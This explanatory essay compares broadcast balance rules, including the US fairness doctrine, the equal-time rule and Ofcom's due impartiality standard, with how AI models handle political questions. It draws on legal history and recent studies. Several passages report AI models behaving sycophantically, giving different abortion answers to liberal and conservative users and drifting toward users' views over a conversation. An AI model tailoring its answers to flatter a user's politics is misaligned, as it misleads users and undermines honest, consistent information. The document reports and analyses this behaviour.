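# Lessons from broadcast balance rules for viewpoint diversity in AI answers

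## What broadcast balance rules and AI answers have in common

Broadcast balance rules legally require radio and television stations to air more than one side of a public dispute. The United States had a broad rule from 1949 to 1987 and still has a narrow one for election candidates. Britain applies its own version today. Regulators wrote these rules for a medium in which a few stations reached almost everyone. AI models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now answer political questions for hundreds of millions of people (Joan Timoneda, *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, 2026). Their developers must choose whether to give one view, several, or none. Broadcasters made the same choice under legal supervision for decades, leaving a long record of the results.

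### Licences and scarce frequencies

A broadcast licence is a government permit to transmit on a particular frequency in a particular area. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) decides who gets one. Under the U.S. Code, a licence lasts at most eight years, and the FCC may renew it if renewal would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". This standard lets the FCC influence what stations broadcast, because a station that neglects the public interest can lose its licence.

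Balance rules were justified by the scarcity of broadcast channels. Two stations on the same frequency in the same town drown each other out, which happened often before 1927, when private operators picked their own frequencies. Someone had to assign the channels, and most of the people who wanted one had to be shut out. In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court concluded that a broadcaster who holds a scarce channel by government grant has no right to keep everyone else off it, and that the interests of viewers and listeners come first. The FCC still reasons this way. In a May 2026 notice to stations, it described licensees as public trustees who use valuable spectrum for free and owe the public something in return (FCC, 2026).

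Three rules grew out of this thinking or something close to it. The fairness doctrine, a US policy from 1949 to 1987, required broadcasters to cover controversial public issues and air contrasting views on them. The equal-time rule, a US statutory rule still in force, requires broadcasters to offer rival candidates for an office comparable broadcast opportunities. Under due impartiality, the British standard, the necessary balance depends on the subject and the programme. The regulator Ofcom (2025) states in its guidance that this standard does not mean an equal division of time.

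American newspapers never had such a duty. Florida tried to impose one with a law that let candidates demand free space to answer a paper's attacks, but the Supreme Court unanimously struck it down in 1974. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo (1974)*, the law's supporters argued that print was scarce too, because many cities had only one newspaper and starting a rival was very hard. The Court did not accept that market concentration could justify regulating newspapers the way radio interference had justified regulating broadcasters. The scarcity argument weakened even for broadcasting as new technology increased the number of outlets, and the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Fairness Doctrine* lists this among the pressures that led the FCC to abolish the policy in 1987.

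### How a model comes to answer as it does

A language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train it to do this on enormous collections of text, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model contains a lot of knowledge but does not yet work as an assistant. Timoneda gives the example of a model that is given the question "What is the capital of France?" and produces a similar question about Germany, because lists of questions are common in text. Developers fix this by training the model further on prompts paired with good responses.

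Developers then have people rank several answers to the same prompt, build a second model that predicts those rankings, and adjust the first model until its answers score well. This stage makes models more useful and less offensive. But raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so the model also learns to agree with its users. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and it matters for political questions.

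Developers also add instructions. Some are written rules for the raters, and others are in a system prompt, which is text the company places before the user's conversation. Developers may also use filters that block requests or change replies. Outsiders usually cannot tell which of these stages produced a particular sentence, whereas at a broadcast station they can ask the editor why a guest got ten minutes.

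The default response is what a model answers when nobody has instructed it to take a side or to balance. Defaults vary considerably between companies. Timoneda asked six models, chosen in July 2026, whether abortion should be legal. When the user had revealed nothing about themselves beforehand, GPT-5.5 nearly always gave a view, averaging 6.79 on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases). Grok 4.3 almost never did, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemma, Mistral and DeepSeek never did. Timoneda counted an answer as a refusal if it set out the different sides without endorsing any. On abortion, then, many models already behave by default much as a balance rule would require a station to behave, although no regulator told them to.

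### Settled, contested and mixed questions

Whether that default is good depends on the question. A settled question is a question of fact on which the evidence and the relevant experts clearly support one answer. Whether childhood vaccines cause autism is a clear example. A World Health Organization committee examined 31 studies published between 2010 and August 2025 and again found no causal link (UN News, *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism*, 2025). *Study of 2.5 million children finds no link* (Dolan, 2026) later reported on health records that showed no increase in autism diagnoses among children who had the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine before the age of two.

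People in power can still dispute a settled question. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention revised its website to say that evidence does not support the claim "vaccines do not cause autism", as The Transmitter reported in *Autism scientists push back on CDC's inaccurate vaccine claims*. President Trump has publicly blamed childhood vaccines for a rise in autism. Yet research started by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had produced no evidence of a link by August 2026, as Seitz and Armour (2026) reported in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*. Such disputes are a problem for any rule based only on whether people disagree publicly. Ofcom, for instance, defines matters of political controversy as issues on which politicians, industry or the media are in debate. The vaccine question could meet that definition,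 and some other criterion has to determine how much room each side gets.

A contested question is one on which informed people reasonably disagree, because their values differ or the evidence is inconclusive. Whether abortion should be legal is an example. Two doctors may agree on every medical fact about a pregnancy and still disagree about the moral standing of the fetus, or about how far the state may override a woman's decision. More studies like those that settled the vaccine question would not resolve their disagreement.

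Many political questions fall between these two. A mixed question combines settled factual claims with open factual or value claims. One example is whether a country should adopt a carbon tax, a charge on carbon dioxide emissions. The claim that human emissions are warming the planet is settled. There is a wider range of defensible answers to the factual questions of how much a given tax rate would cut emissions in a given country and how it would affect household bills. Whether the present generation should bear the cost, and which of its households should, are questions of values.

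False balance means presenting a settled question as open by making unequally supported views look comparable. For example, an answer might give equal space to scientists who find no link between vaccines and autism and to people who believe there is one. Premature closure means presenting a contested question as settled. An answer about the carbon tax can make either error. It can treat warming itself as a matter of opinion, or it can go straight from the fact of warming to the conclusion that the tax is right, even though people can accept the science and prefer regulation, subsidies or a smaller bill.

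### Where a model resembles a station

AI answers resemble broadcasting most in their reach. A few companies supply the models that most people use, so one decision about a default response can affect a huge number of conversations, much as one network's editorial policy once affected many households. The companies can also change these defaults without announcing it.

Such influence matters because conversations with AI models can change people's views. Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, randomly assigned 4,088 people in the United States either to discuss a policy topic with one of six leading models or to chat with it about travel. Nobody instructed the models to persuade. The policy conversations lasted about ten minutes on average, and afterwards 44 percent of the people who had discussed US political issues said the exchange had changed their views. Their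 ratings of the proposals moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Some of that is surely noise, since people rarely give identical answers twice, but views shifted significantly more than in the travel group.

The direction of the shifts is somewhat reassuring because it tended to match the direction of shifts in earlier deliberative polls, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and debates in small groups. But the polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, and the conversations with models did not. Hewitt and colleagues found no significant overall difference between the six models in their effect on people's views, so a user who switched from one company's model to another's would probably not have avoided the influence, at least on these topics.

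Stray (2025) explains in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* why developers should not train a model to leave opinions exactly where they were. Because good arguments change minds, such training would reward the model for withholding them and even for lying. A parent who suspects that vaccines cause autism ought to be able to learn otherwise. It is more useful to ask which kinds of influence are fair, and broadcasting regulators ended up asking the same question.

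A model's influence, like a broadcaster's, also depends on trust. In the experiment reported in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic question on which they disagreed with most academic economists. Some first read a warning that the model was biased, and one version showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside a politician from the party they opposed. The model persuaded people less when they thought it was partisan. A reputation for neutrality therefore adds to a speaker's influence, and a slant that nobody notices can persuade people more than an open one. A model that people think is partisan will also have a harder time correcting a false belief about vaccines.

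### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers can learn from experience with broadcasting, but very little broadcasting law would bind them. The legal basis for broadcast balance rules does not carry over to AI, because nobody in the United States needs a frequency or a licence to offer a chatbot, and one company's model does not interfere with another's. The AI market is concentrated, but the Supreme Court did not accept concentration as grounds for regulation in the newspaper case. The American equal-time rule does not even apply when a broadcaster puts a programme on the internet. In February 2026, lawyers for the CBS network told the talk-show host Stephen Colbert that he could not broadcast an interview with the candidate James Talarico, so Colbert put it on YouTube. Revolutions in Communication's *Fairness Doctrine & the Equal Time Rule* uses the episode to show how narrow the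 rule's scope has become.

A second difference is that broadcasters can achieve balance over time. A station can run a one-sided documentary on Monday and a debate about it on Thursday. Ofcom has long allowed this, provided that the programmes are linked, fall within an appropriate period and address a similar audience. A person who asks a model about the carbon tax may read only one answer, so balance across the answers it gives other people doesn't help that reader.

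An average score can hide differences in what a model tells different users. Timoneda imagines three models with the same middling average on abortion. One always declines to answer, another gives everyone the same balanced answer, and the third tells liberals that abortion should be legal and conservatives that it should not. Something like the third case occurred in the experiment, where scripted users revealed their politics before asking. GPT-5.5's answers averaged 8.40 for strongly liberal users and 4.82 for strongly conservative ones. Ofcom has a stricter requirement for major controversies, which broadcasters must balance within each programme or in clearly linked and timely ones. That looks like the better precedent for AI answers, since a user may see only one.

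A producer decides what a programme will ask and in what words, but a model's user decides both, often with a slant, and no broadcasting rule had to deal with that. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put matched questions to ten models and changed only the loaded terms, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". The change reversed the side that the model supported in 16.9 percent of pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and in 4.2 percent for closed ones. The terms are not perfect synonyms, so some of these reversals may be a fair response to a different meaning. But on multiple-choice questions, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9 percent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in no more than 0.9 percent, which suggests that developers can reduce the effect.

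Unlike someone listening to a broadcast, a user who finds an AI model's answer on abortion thin can ask for the best case on the other side, or for the evidence behind a claim, and get it in seconds. The first answer therefore doesn't have to include everything that a documentary would.

A model's answers can drift towards the user's views in longer conversations, since each message reveals more about the user. In Timoneda's abortion conversations, the users stated their position in four successive messages, and DeepSeek's replies leaned towards the user about three times as strongly after the fourth as after the first. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) reports that models in multi-turn debates conceded more to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones. On climate change, however, five of Timoneda's six models kept to the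 scientific consensus regardless of who asked. The drift seems to be worst on contested questions, where a reader has no expert consensus to check the answer against.

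## How the fairness doctrine worked

In 1941 the FCC told radio stations that they could not use the air to promote their own opinions. Neither broadcasters nor listeners were sure how far the ban went, so the FCC held hearings in 1948 with some 49 witnesses. In 1949 the FCC's *Editorializing by Broadcast Licensees* lifted the ban on editorials and set out the duties that became known as the fairness doctrine.

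### Two duties and what they left open

The fairness doctrine required stations to give a reasonable share of airtime to public issues that mattered in their communities, including controversial ones. They also had to give the public a reasonable chance to hear the contrasting positions that responsible people held on those issues. A station had to seek out critics, not just agree to put them on when they asked, because the FCC thought listeners were unlikely to hear a balanced discussion unless the station worked at it.

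The word "reasonable" left nearly everything else to the station, which chose the subjects, the format, the shades of opinion and the speakers. Opposing views could air in a different programme and did not need equal airtime, as the FCC's 1974 *Fairness Report* later confirmed. Nobody had a right to appear in person, since the station could decide that someone else would put the case better. An opponent could not keep a subject off the air by refusing an invitation. But a station could not "stack the cards" by choosing speakers who would make one side look bad.

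The FCC saw some benefit in letting stations declare their opinions because it thought open argument was less dangerous than secretly slanted programmes. A licensee could argue for a position but could not suppress or distort the basic information people needed to judge it. Commissioner E. M. Webster voted for the report but complained that it read like an academic treatise when station managers needed to know what they could and could not do.

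The FCC was confident that it could enforce the doctrine without taking sides. It could fault a station for airing only supporters of a bill before Congress, for example, without forming any opinion of the bill. That approach works for a bill with two obvious camps. But someone also had to decide which positions were "responsible", and the FCC took sides on that question when it told stations that it did not intend to secure airtime for Communists or Communist views.

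### What happened to a complaint

The FCC waited for people to complain about fairness rather than monitoring broadcasts itself. *Broadcast Fairness* (Rowan, 1984) traces what happened when they did. The Media Institute, which opposed government control of broadcast news, paid for the book, but much of the account comes from FCC files and interviews with people on all sides of the process.

Staff filed about half of all complaint letters without a reply. About half of the remaining writers received a five-page form explaining what a complaint had to contain, and most of them never wrote again. To get further, a complainant had to name the station and the time of the broadcast, identify the issue, explain why it was controversial and important, and accurately summarise the views the station had aired. The hardest part was giving grounds for believing the station had not presented contrasting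 views elsewhere in its schedule, which only a regular viewer or listener could plausibly do.

The FCC made the complaint process difficult on purpose. "Of course we make it tough," said Milton Gross, the official in charge of fairness complaints. The FCC reasoned that stations would air blander programming if they had to answer every complaint.

When a complaint met the standard, the FCC asked the station to reply. The complainant could respond, the station had the last word, and the staff ruled on the written record. The loser could appeal to the commissioners and then to the federal courts. Between 1979 and 1981 the commissioners upheld their staff in all 18 appeals. By then the average case took more than a year.

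The FCC considered only whether the station had acted reasonably and in good faith. In 1979 a motorcyclists' group complained that a CBS report had treated opponents of compulsory helmets unfairly by letting a "dummy" speak against helmet laws and a "city slicker" speak for them. After 19 months the FCC counted 30 seconds for helmets and 15 seconds against, and decided that this was reasonable. It would not assess how well each side had come across, because that would have meant second-guessing the editors.

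The FCC was just as reluctant to judge accuracy, despite what it had written about facts in 1949. As Rowan explains, a viewer who thought a news report was false needed evidence of deliberate distortion from outside the broadcast itself, such as testimony from an insider at the station. The doctrine could get a second view on the air, but it did little to ensure that either view was true.

Few complainants won. In fiscal year 1973, the FCC received 2,406 complaints, sent stations 94 letters of inquiry and issued seven rulings against them, according to a statement by Commissioner Benjamin Hooks attached to the agency's 1974 report. The D.C. Circuit (1979) cited nearly the same totals for complaints and inquiries. In fiscal year 1980, according to Rowan, the FCC recorded 10,301 fairness matters, asked stations to respond in 28 of them and issued six rulings against stations. Most of those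 matters were telephone calls, which almost never led to further action, but six rulings would be less than 1 percent of the letters alone. In 1981 the FCC ruled against three stations, all for failing to identify a sponsor properly and none solely for unbalanced programming.

A station that lost usually received a letter of admonition or a request to explain how it would correct the problem. The FCC could also shorten a licence, refuse to renew it or revoke it, but it almost never did. A 1980 San Francisco case shows how the usual remedy worked. The radio station KKHI had run 135 advertisements for a ballot measure against rent control and apparently none on the other side. Opponents complained, and the FCC gave KKHI four days to answer, then rejected its first answer as too vague. KKHI then gave the opponents 42 free advertisements and scheduled statements by a newspaper editor and a local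 minister, which satisfied both the opponents and the FCC.

### The dispute over "Pensions: The Broken Promise"

Someone has to decide what the issue is before anyone can count the minutes given to each side. In September 1972, NBC broadcast a documentary about workers who had lost their private pensions. One man had worked for a supermarket chain for 17 years and lost his job and his pension rights when it closed his warehouse. Others had lost their jobs shortly before they would have qualified for a pension. Near the end, the presenter, Edwin Newman, said that there were many good pension plans, and then called the situation deplorable.

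Accuracy in Media, a group that campaigned against what it saw as biased news, complained that NBC had shown no satisfied pensioners and had made failure seem typical. NBC replied that the programme was about some problems in some pension plans, and that there was no controversy to balance because nobody denied those problems existed. The FCC's staff ruled against NBC in May 1973, on the day the network received a Peabody Award for the programme, and the commissioners upheld the ruling in December. Both thought NBC had presented one side of a larger debate over how well the private pension system worked overall and whether the government should regulate it.

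A federal appeals court reversed the FCC's decision. In *National Broadcasting Company Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*, Leventhal (1974) explained that the commissioners had decided for themselves what the programme was about, when the law allowed them to step in only if NBC's own description was unreasonable. Judge Leventhal conceded that the court might have supported the FCC's reading if the law had left the choice to the FCC rather than the broadcaster.

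Leventhal also worried about investigative journalism. A report that some police officers take bribes is not a report on the police in general, and journalists could hardly expose corruption if they had to give equal weight to honest officers. Viewers may well draw wider conclusions, but these vary too much for a regulator to hold the journalist responsible for all of them. The same court had pointed out in an earlier case that not every newsworthy subject is a controversial issue, when it turned down a Communist who wanted time to answer a broadcast about her.

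NBC's argument was slightly stronger. It gave the FCC reviews by some 25 television critics, and most described the programme much as NBC did. But several took it as a judgment on the whole pension system, and one man in the film called private pensions essentially a consumer fraud. If broadcasters had full control over how to define the issue, they could avoid most balance obligations by defining it narrowly. The court left the FCC limited power to reject an unreasonable definition.

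The full court vacated the opinion in December 1974 after agreeing to rehear the case, and it vacated the judgment the following July, so Leventhal's reasoning never became binding precedent. AI developers now face the same problem. When someone asks a model for examples of pension plans that failed, the developer has to decide whether the answer should mention how common failure is. Newman's remark about good plans suggests one sensible solution, since it took only a few seconds and did not weaken the rest of the programme.

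### Free replies and personal attacks

KKHI gave its advertisements away because of a 1963 ruling about the Cullman Broadcasting Company. The ruling required a station that had sold time to one side of a controversial issue to present the other side for free if it could find nobody to pay. Solicitor General Erwin Griswold told the U.S. Supreme Court during argument in *United States v. Radio Television News Directors Association* (1969) that offering to sell time to the opponents did not meet this obligation.

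Some broadcasters thought the rule invited abuse. A campaign could spend its whole budget on newspapers and billboards, wait for its opponents to buy radio time, and then demand free airtime to reply. The FCC admitted in 1974 that this could happen but kept the rule, because it cared more about the public hearing both sides than about a few campaigns getting a subsidy. The tactic was also risky, since the rule did not guarantee a campaign as much time as its opponents had bought.

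The personal-attack rule was stricter and more specific. It applied when a broadcast about a controversial issue attacked the honesty, character or integrity of an identified person or group. The station had to notify them, supply a script, tape or summary, and offer time to reply. Unlike the general duty of balance, the rule entitled a particular person or group to airtime, and the FCC could fine a station that ignored it. A companion rule required stations to offer reply time when they endorsed or opposed a candidate. Both rules left less room for argument than the general duty, which could lead to disputes over what a documentary was about.

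### Cigarettes and the end of a controversy

In 1967 the FCC applied the doctrine to ordinary cigarette advertisements. It reasoned that commercials showing healthy, carefree smokers presented one side of the controversy over smoking and health, so stations that ran them also had to broadcast warnings. A federal appeals court agreed in 1968. The FCC also applied the principle in reverse. It told a station that refused cigarette advertisements that if it broadcast warnings, it would have to carry pro-smoking messages too.

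Congress then banned cigarette advertising from radio and television from the beginning of 1971. Tobacco companies wanted airtime to answer the warnings still on the air. The FCC refused to make broadcasters provide it, because it held that a broadcaster could now reasonably conclude that the harm from smoking was no longer controversial. The companies sued and lost. In *Larus & Brother Company, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Butzner (1971) accepted the FCC's reasons for changing its mind: three years of government health reports, a stronger warning on cigarette packets, and the advertising ban itself. Judge Butzner wrote that the doctrine required "a current judgment" and would lose its vitality if nobody could ever decide that a controversy was over.

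This was the closest the doctrine came to a rule for settled questions, and it was sensible. The tobacco industry still disputed the evidence, but its objections alone did not keep the question open. The FCC also separated the settled part of the subject from the rest, so smoking policy became a mixed question, in the terms used for AI answers. Particular studies, statistics and proposals for government action could still be controversial, and stations that discussed them might have to let the industry reply.

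Still, the FCC relied heavily on Congress and federal health officials to conclude that the science was settled, and in this case they were right. A regulator who used the same method for vaccines and autism today would find that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention website contradicts the research.

Environmental groups soon asked for the same treatment of other products. In 1971 an appeals court sided with a group that wanted to answer advertisements for large cars and high-octane petrol because these products contributed to air pollution. Almost any advertisement could raise a public issue under that reasoning, and in 1974 the FCC limited the doctrine to advertisements that discussed a public issue in an "obvious and meaningful way".

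### Red Lion and the Florida newspaper

The case that tested the doctrine's constitutionality began at a small station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania. In November 1964 it broadcast a 15-minute talk in which the preacher Billy James Hargis attacked the journalist Fred Cook over a book Cook had written. Cook asked for time to reply. The station's lawyer later told the U.S. Supreme Court that the station had offered to sell Cook the time, or to give it to him free if he said he could not pay. Cook refused either to pay or to say that he couldn't. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time anyway, and the Court upheld the order in 1969.

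The Court also used its scarcity argument, which put listeners ahead of the station, to answer the broadcasters' free-speech objection. It reasoned that the fairness doctrine served the First Amendment by keeping a private licensee from monopolising the discussion.

Broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversial topics to escape the cost of airing replies. The justices took the warning seriously but thought it speculative, and the FCC had assured them that stations were not doing this. They said they would reconsider if experience showed that the rules reduced the amount and quality of coverage. They also declined to approve every aspect of the doctrine.

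Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo*, the Court accepted the same prediction about newspapers. The case concerned Florida's right-of-reply law, and the justices reasoned that editors required to print replies might well decide it was safer to avoid controversy. They also objected to the government interfering with editors' choices about what to print and how to treat it. Cook's reply on the radio was very similar to a candidate's reply in a newspaper, and both rules could deter the speech that triggered them. The only difference was the scarcity of broadcast channels. The constitutional basis of the fairness doctrine would therefore weaken if channels became plentiful, or if someone could show that stations were in fact saying less.

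### The case for the doctrine

The doctrine's defenders could point to Jackson, Mississippi, where the television station WLBT had used its licence to defend segregation. It interrupted network news coverage of the civil rights movement and refused to carry local programmes about integration. When James Meredith tried to enrol as the first Black student at the University of Mississippi, WLBT's general manager went on air and urged white viewers to rally at the campus to keep Black students out. According to Rowan, the broadcasting executive Fred Friendly found no record that the station had invited a Black person to discuss a controversial issue during those years.

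The United Church of Christ and others challenged WLBT's licence in 1964. The FCC renewed it for a year anyway. In 1966 an appeals court ruled that members of the public could take part in licence proceedings and sent the case back. The FCC again sided with the station, and in 1969 the court ordered the FCC to take the licence away. A large Black population had depended on WLBT, which shut them out of public debate, and competition had not solved the problem.

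The WLBT case is strong evidence that broadcasters needed some public obligation. It gives weaker support to the FCC's enforcement of the doctrine, because the FCC twice tried to let WLBT keep its licence. The case also concerned discrimination across the station's whole schedule, including entertainment, so a duty to balance particular issues would have addressed only part of the problem.

Defenders also had a good answer to complaints about the burden. Hooks, the FCC's first Black commissioner, thought the hardship broadcasters described was hard to reconcile with only seven adverse rulings in a year. A station that lost usually had to broadcast another view but did not have to withdraw its own. Rowan found that stations often gave airtime to organised groups to avoid a dispute at the FCC, so the small number of rulings understates the doctrine's effect. Rowan described this as stations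 giving in to pressure, though someone who had no other way onto the air could fairly say the doctrine was working.

But a station could win and still face large legal bills. Henry Geller, a former general counsel of the FCC, cited one that had spent about $25,000 on lawyers before the FCC cleared it, 21 months after the broadcast. Geller wanted to keep the duty but change how the FCC enforced it. Until 1962 the FCC had generally held fairness complaints until a station's licence renewal, when it could look at the whole record. Geller argued in the pensions case that the FCC should return to that practice and act only against bad faith or reckless disregard of the duty. Leventhal called this a serious proposal but left it for the FCC to consider first. Geller's version of the doctrine looks like the best that anyone proposed, because the FCC could still have caught a station like WLBT at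 renewal, and NBC would not have spent two years defending one documentary.

### Repeal

The FCC turned against the doctrine under President Reagan. Its *Fairness Report* (1985) concluded that the growth in radio, television and cable outlets now gave the public enough variety, and that the doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial issues. The year before, the Supreme Court had said that it would have to reconsider *Red Lion* if the FCC showed that the doctrine reduced speech, and the report made that finding.

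The FCC nevertheless kept the doctrine for the time being because it was not sure it had the power to drop it. In 1959, when Congress exempted news programmes from the equal-time rule for candidates, it wrote that broadcasters must still allow reasonable discussion of conflicting views. If those words had turned the doctrine into law, only Congress could repeal it, but in 1986 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that they had not.

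The last case concerned a television station in Syracuse, New York, that had run advertisements supporting a nuclear power plant. The FCC had found the station in violation for not presenting the other side. The station argued that the doctrine was unconstitutional, and in January 1987 the appeals court told the FCC to address that argument. Congress passed a bill to make the doctrine law, but Reagan vetoed it in June. In August the FCC ruled for the station and stopped enforcing the doctrine, which it now considered unconstitutional and contrary to the public interest.

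The appeals court upheld that decision in 1989. It accepted the FCC's judgment that the doctrine no longer served the public interest, but did not decide whether the doctrine violated the First Amendment. Red Lion, which had upheld the doctrine, therefore remained good law after the doctrine ended. The personal-attack rule stayed in force until 2000.

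## How the equal-time rule works

Congress adopted the equal-time rule in the Radio Act of 1927, before the fairness doctrine existed, and the rule is still in force although the doctrine has ended. It is now section 315 of the Communications Act of 1934. It applies only to candidates for public office, but it gives them a definite claim to airtime, whereas the fairness doctrine required only balance that a station could reasonably defend.

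### From an appearance to a claim

The equal-time rule covers legally qualified candidates rather than subjects. To qualify, a person must have publicly announced a run for office and be eligible under state or federal law to hold it, among other requirements in the FCC's rules. Party and popularity make no difference. More than 60 people qualified in California's 2026 primary for governor, according to ABC's *Petition for Declaratory Ruling* (2026).

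The station's duty begins when it lets one of these candidates "use" its airtime. The law firm Wiley, in *FCC Seeks Comment on Whether ABC's The View Qualifies* (2026), describes a use as a positive on-air appearance. The appearance doesn't have to be political. Macmillan's *Political Broadcasts and Equal Opportunity* recounts that from the late 1960s through the 1980s, many stations refused to show Ronald Reagan's old films because his opponents could have demanded free time in return.

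Every other candidate for the same office may then ask for an equal opportunity. The station owes time only to those who request it, according to Freedom Forum's *What Is the Equal Opportunities Rule?* (2026). It doesn't have to seek out rivals, whereas under the fairness doctrine it had to seek out critics. But it must record any free time in its online political file as soon as possible, and rivals can use that record to make a claim.

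The name "equal time" is slightly misleading, because the FCC requires comparable time and placement, not identical airtime. A station that gave one candidate an early-evening slot could not offer a rival one at three in the morning, because the audience would be much smaller. If the first candidate paid nothing, the rivals pay nothing either. In the 45 days before a primary and the 60 days before a general election, the U.S. Code bars stations from charging candidates more than their lowest rate for the same kind of slot.

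Complying with the rule can be simple. Shortly before the 2024 presidential election, Kamala Harris appeared briefly on NBC's comedy show *Saturday Night Live*. Brendan Carr, then an FCC commissioner and now its chairman, accused the network of breaking the rule. But NBC did not break it, because it offered time to Donald Trump, as Terry and Ugland (2026) explain in *Unequal Enforcement Of The Equal Time Rule*.

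A station can also avoid the rule by keeping every candidate off the air, since section 315 does not require it to admit any. That option is mostly limited to state and local races because a separate section of the Act requires stations to give or sell reasonable access to federal candidates, as the FCC told broadcasters in a 1980 guide.

### Opportunities, not content

A station cannot censor what a candidate says in this time, even to cut an insult or a falsehood. For that reason, the U.S. Supreme Court held in 1959 that stations were not liable when a candidate's broadcast libelled someone. Section 315 comes closest to regulating content in its rule on advertising rates. A candidate for federal office who mentions a rival in an advertisement loses the right to the lowest rate unless the advertisement identifies the candidate and states that he or she approved it.

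The rule therefore requires equal opportunities, whatever candidates do with them. A station complies even if one candidate discusses taxes and another sings. This means the FCC can avoid arguments like the one it had with NBC over what the pensions documentary was about. To check a claim, an official mostly needs to know who appeared, when, for how long, on what terms, and whether a rival asked for time.

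Because the rule is so simple, it gives no protection against error. A candidate who used free airtime to claim that vaccines cause autism would be entitled to make the claim in full, and a rival given the same time might never mention vaccines.

### Lar Daly and the news exemptions

For a long time the FCC did not treat news coverage of a candidate as a "use". It reversed its position in 1959, in a case brought by Lar Daly, a perennial candidate who was running for mayor of Chicago. Local stations had shown his opponents, including Mayor Richard J. Daley, in their newscasts, and the FCC ruled that Daly was entitled to time as well.

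The ruling followed the words of the statute closely, and it would have made election news very hard to produce. Any report showing a leading candidate could have required the station to offer equal time to everyone else in the race. Congress amended the law that September to exempt candidates' appearances in genuine newscasts, news interviews and on-the-spot coverage of news events, such as party conventions. It also exempted news documentaries if the candidate's appearance was incidental to the subject. The statute requires the news to be "bona fide", so a station cannot avoid the rule just by calling a campaign broadcast a newscast.

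Congress suspended the equal-time rule for the 1960 race for president and vice president, so John F. Kennedy and Richard Nixon could debate on television without the minor candidates. Debates can now qualify as news events, which are exempt from the rule.

The exemptions also introduced a distinction between major and minor candidates, which the basic rule lacks. The FCC explained in 1975 that Congress wanted to help the public consider the major candidates while still giving minor ones reasonable opportunities for airtime. Broadcasters make this distinction mostly through the exemptions, by deciding who is newsworthy.

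### How talk shows became news

The FCC at first read the interview exemption narrowly, and in 1960 refused to apply it to Jack Paar's *Tonight Show*. It began to read the exemption more broadly in 1984, when it reversed an earlier decision and exempted the interviews on *Donahue*, a daytime talk show. It reasoned that Congress had wanted more campaign coverage, and that requiring new programmes to follow the format of older ones such as *Meet the Press* would discourage broadcasters from experimenting.

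The FCC applies three tests to an interview programme: it must be regularly scheduled, the broadcaster or an independent producer must control it, and decisions about guests, content and format must rest on newsworthiness rather than a wish to help or harm a candidate. A published schedule settles the first test and a production contract largely settles the second, but the third depends on motive. In *Donahue* the FCC deferred to broadcasters on motive and asked only whether their claim of newsworthiness was reasonable. Judge Leventhal had treated NBC's description of its pensions documentary in much the same way.

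Almost every programme met the standard. Jerry Springer's show qualified in 1994, *Politically Incorrect with Bill Maher* in 1999, ABC's *The View* in 2002, Howard Stern's radio show in 2003, the interviews on Jay Leno's *Tonight Show* in 2006 and those on the Christian programme *The 700 Club* in 2008. The FCC said in 2003 that a programme meeting the standard did not need to apply for a ruling. By then, an FCC official could no longer say clearly which shows the rule still affected, according to RCFP's *All things not so equal*.

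### The dispute over "The View"

*The View* is a live morning show on which a panel of women discuss politics, entertainment and social issues, often criticising President Trump. Carr had already accused it of giving Democratic candidates a platform without offering Republicans equal time. On 21 January 2026, the FCC notified television stations that they should not assume the Leno ruling covered similar shows, because each ruling applied only to the programme it was issued for. The FCC said it had seen no evidence that any current late-night or daytime talk show would qualify for the exemption, and it encouraged stations that wanted certainty to apply for a ruling. In practice, the notice withdrew the presumption that talk shows were exempt.

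James Talarico, who was running for the U.S. Senate in Texas, appeared on *The View* on 2 February. Nine days later the FCC wrote to KTRK, ABC's station in Houston, to ask whether the station had recorded the appearance in its political file and whether it considered the show exempt. ABC replied the next day that the show was exempt and that the station had therefore not recorded the appearance.

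The notice also led to the dispute at CBS over Stephen Colbert's interview with Talarico. CBS denied ordering Colbert not to broadcast it, and the version he put on YouTube drew more than 9.4 million views, according to TV Technology's *ABC Accuses FCC of Threatening to 'Chill Critical Protected Speech'*. Talarico was in the Democratic primary at the time, so the rivals who could have claimed time from either network were other Democrats. Because the rule covers only candidates for the same office, it is poorly suited to balancing the parties on a talk show.

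On 18 February Carr acknowledged that the FCC was formally investigating *The View*. On 26 March the FCC wrote to KTRK again, pointing out that 19 ABC affiliates in Texas had recorded Talarico's appearance. The FCC took this as a sign that even stations carrying the show disagreed about its status. It also ordered KTRK to file a petition for a ruling, although it had said in 2003 that broadcasters did not need one.

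In its petition, filed on 7 May, ABC said the affiliates had recorded the appearance more than two weeks after the broadcast, apparently because the FCC asked them to. The network relied on the 2002 ruling, which it said nobody had revoked, and argued that the show still met all three conditions. It also challenged the rule itself, arguing that the scarcity of channels no longer justified special duties for broadcasters when people could get political news from podcasts, cable and social media.

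On 22 May, the FCC asked for public comments, including on whether section 315 was constitutional. It received more than 77,000, and ABC said "an undeniable majority" supported its position, as Noveck (2026) reported in *ABC fights back against FCC regulators in dispute over 'The View'*. ABC had encouraged viewers to comment, so the total is better evidence of the campaign's success than of public opinion.

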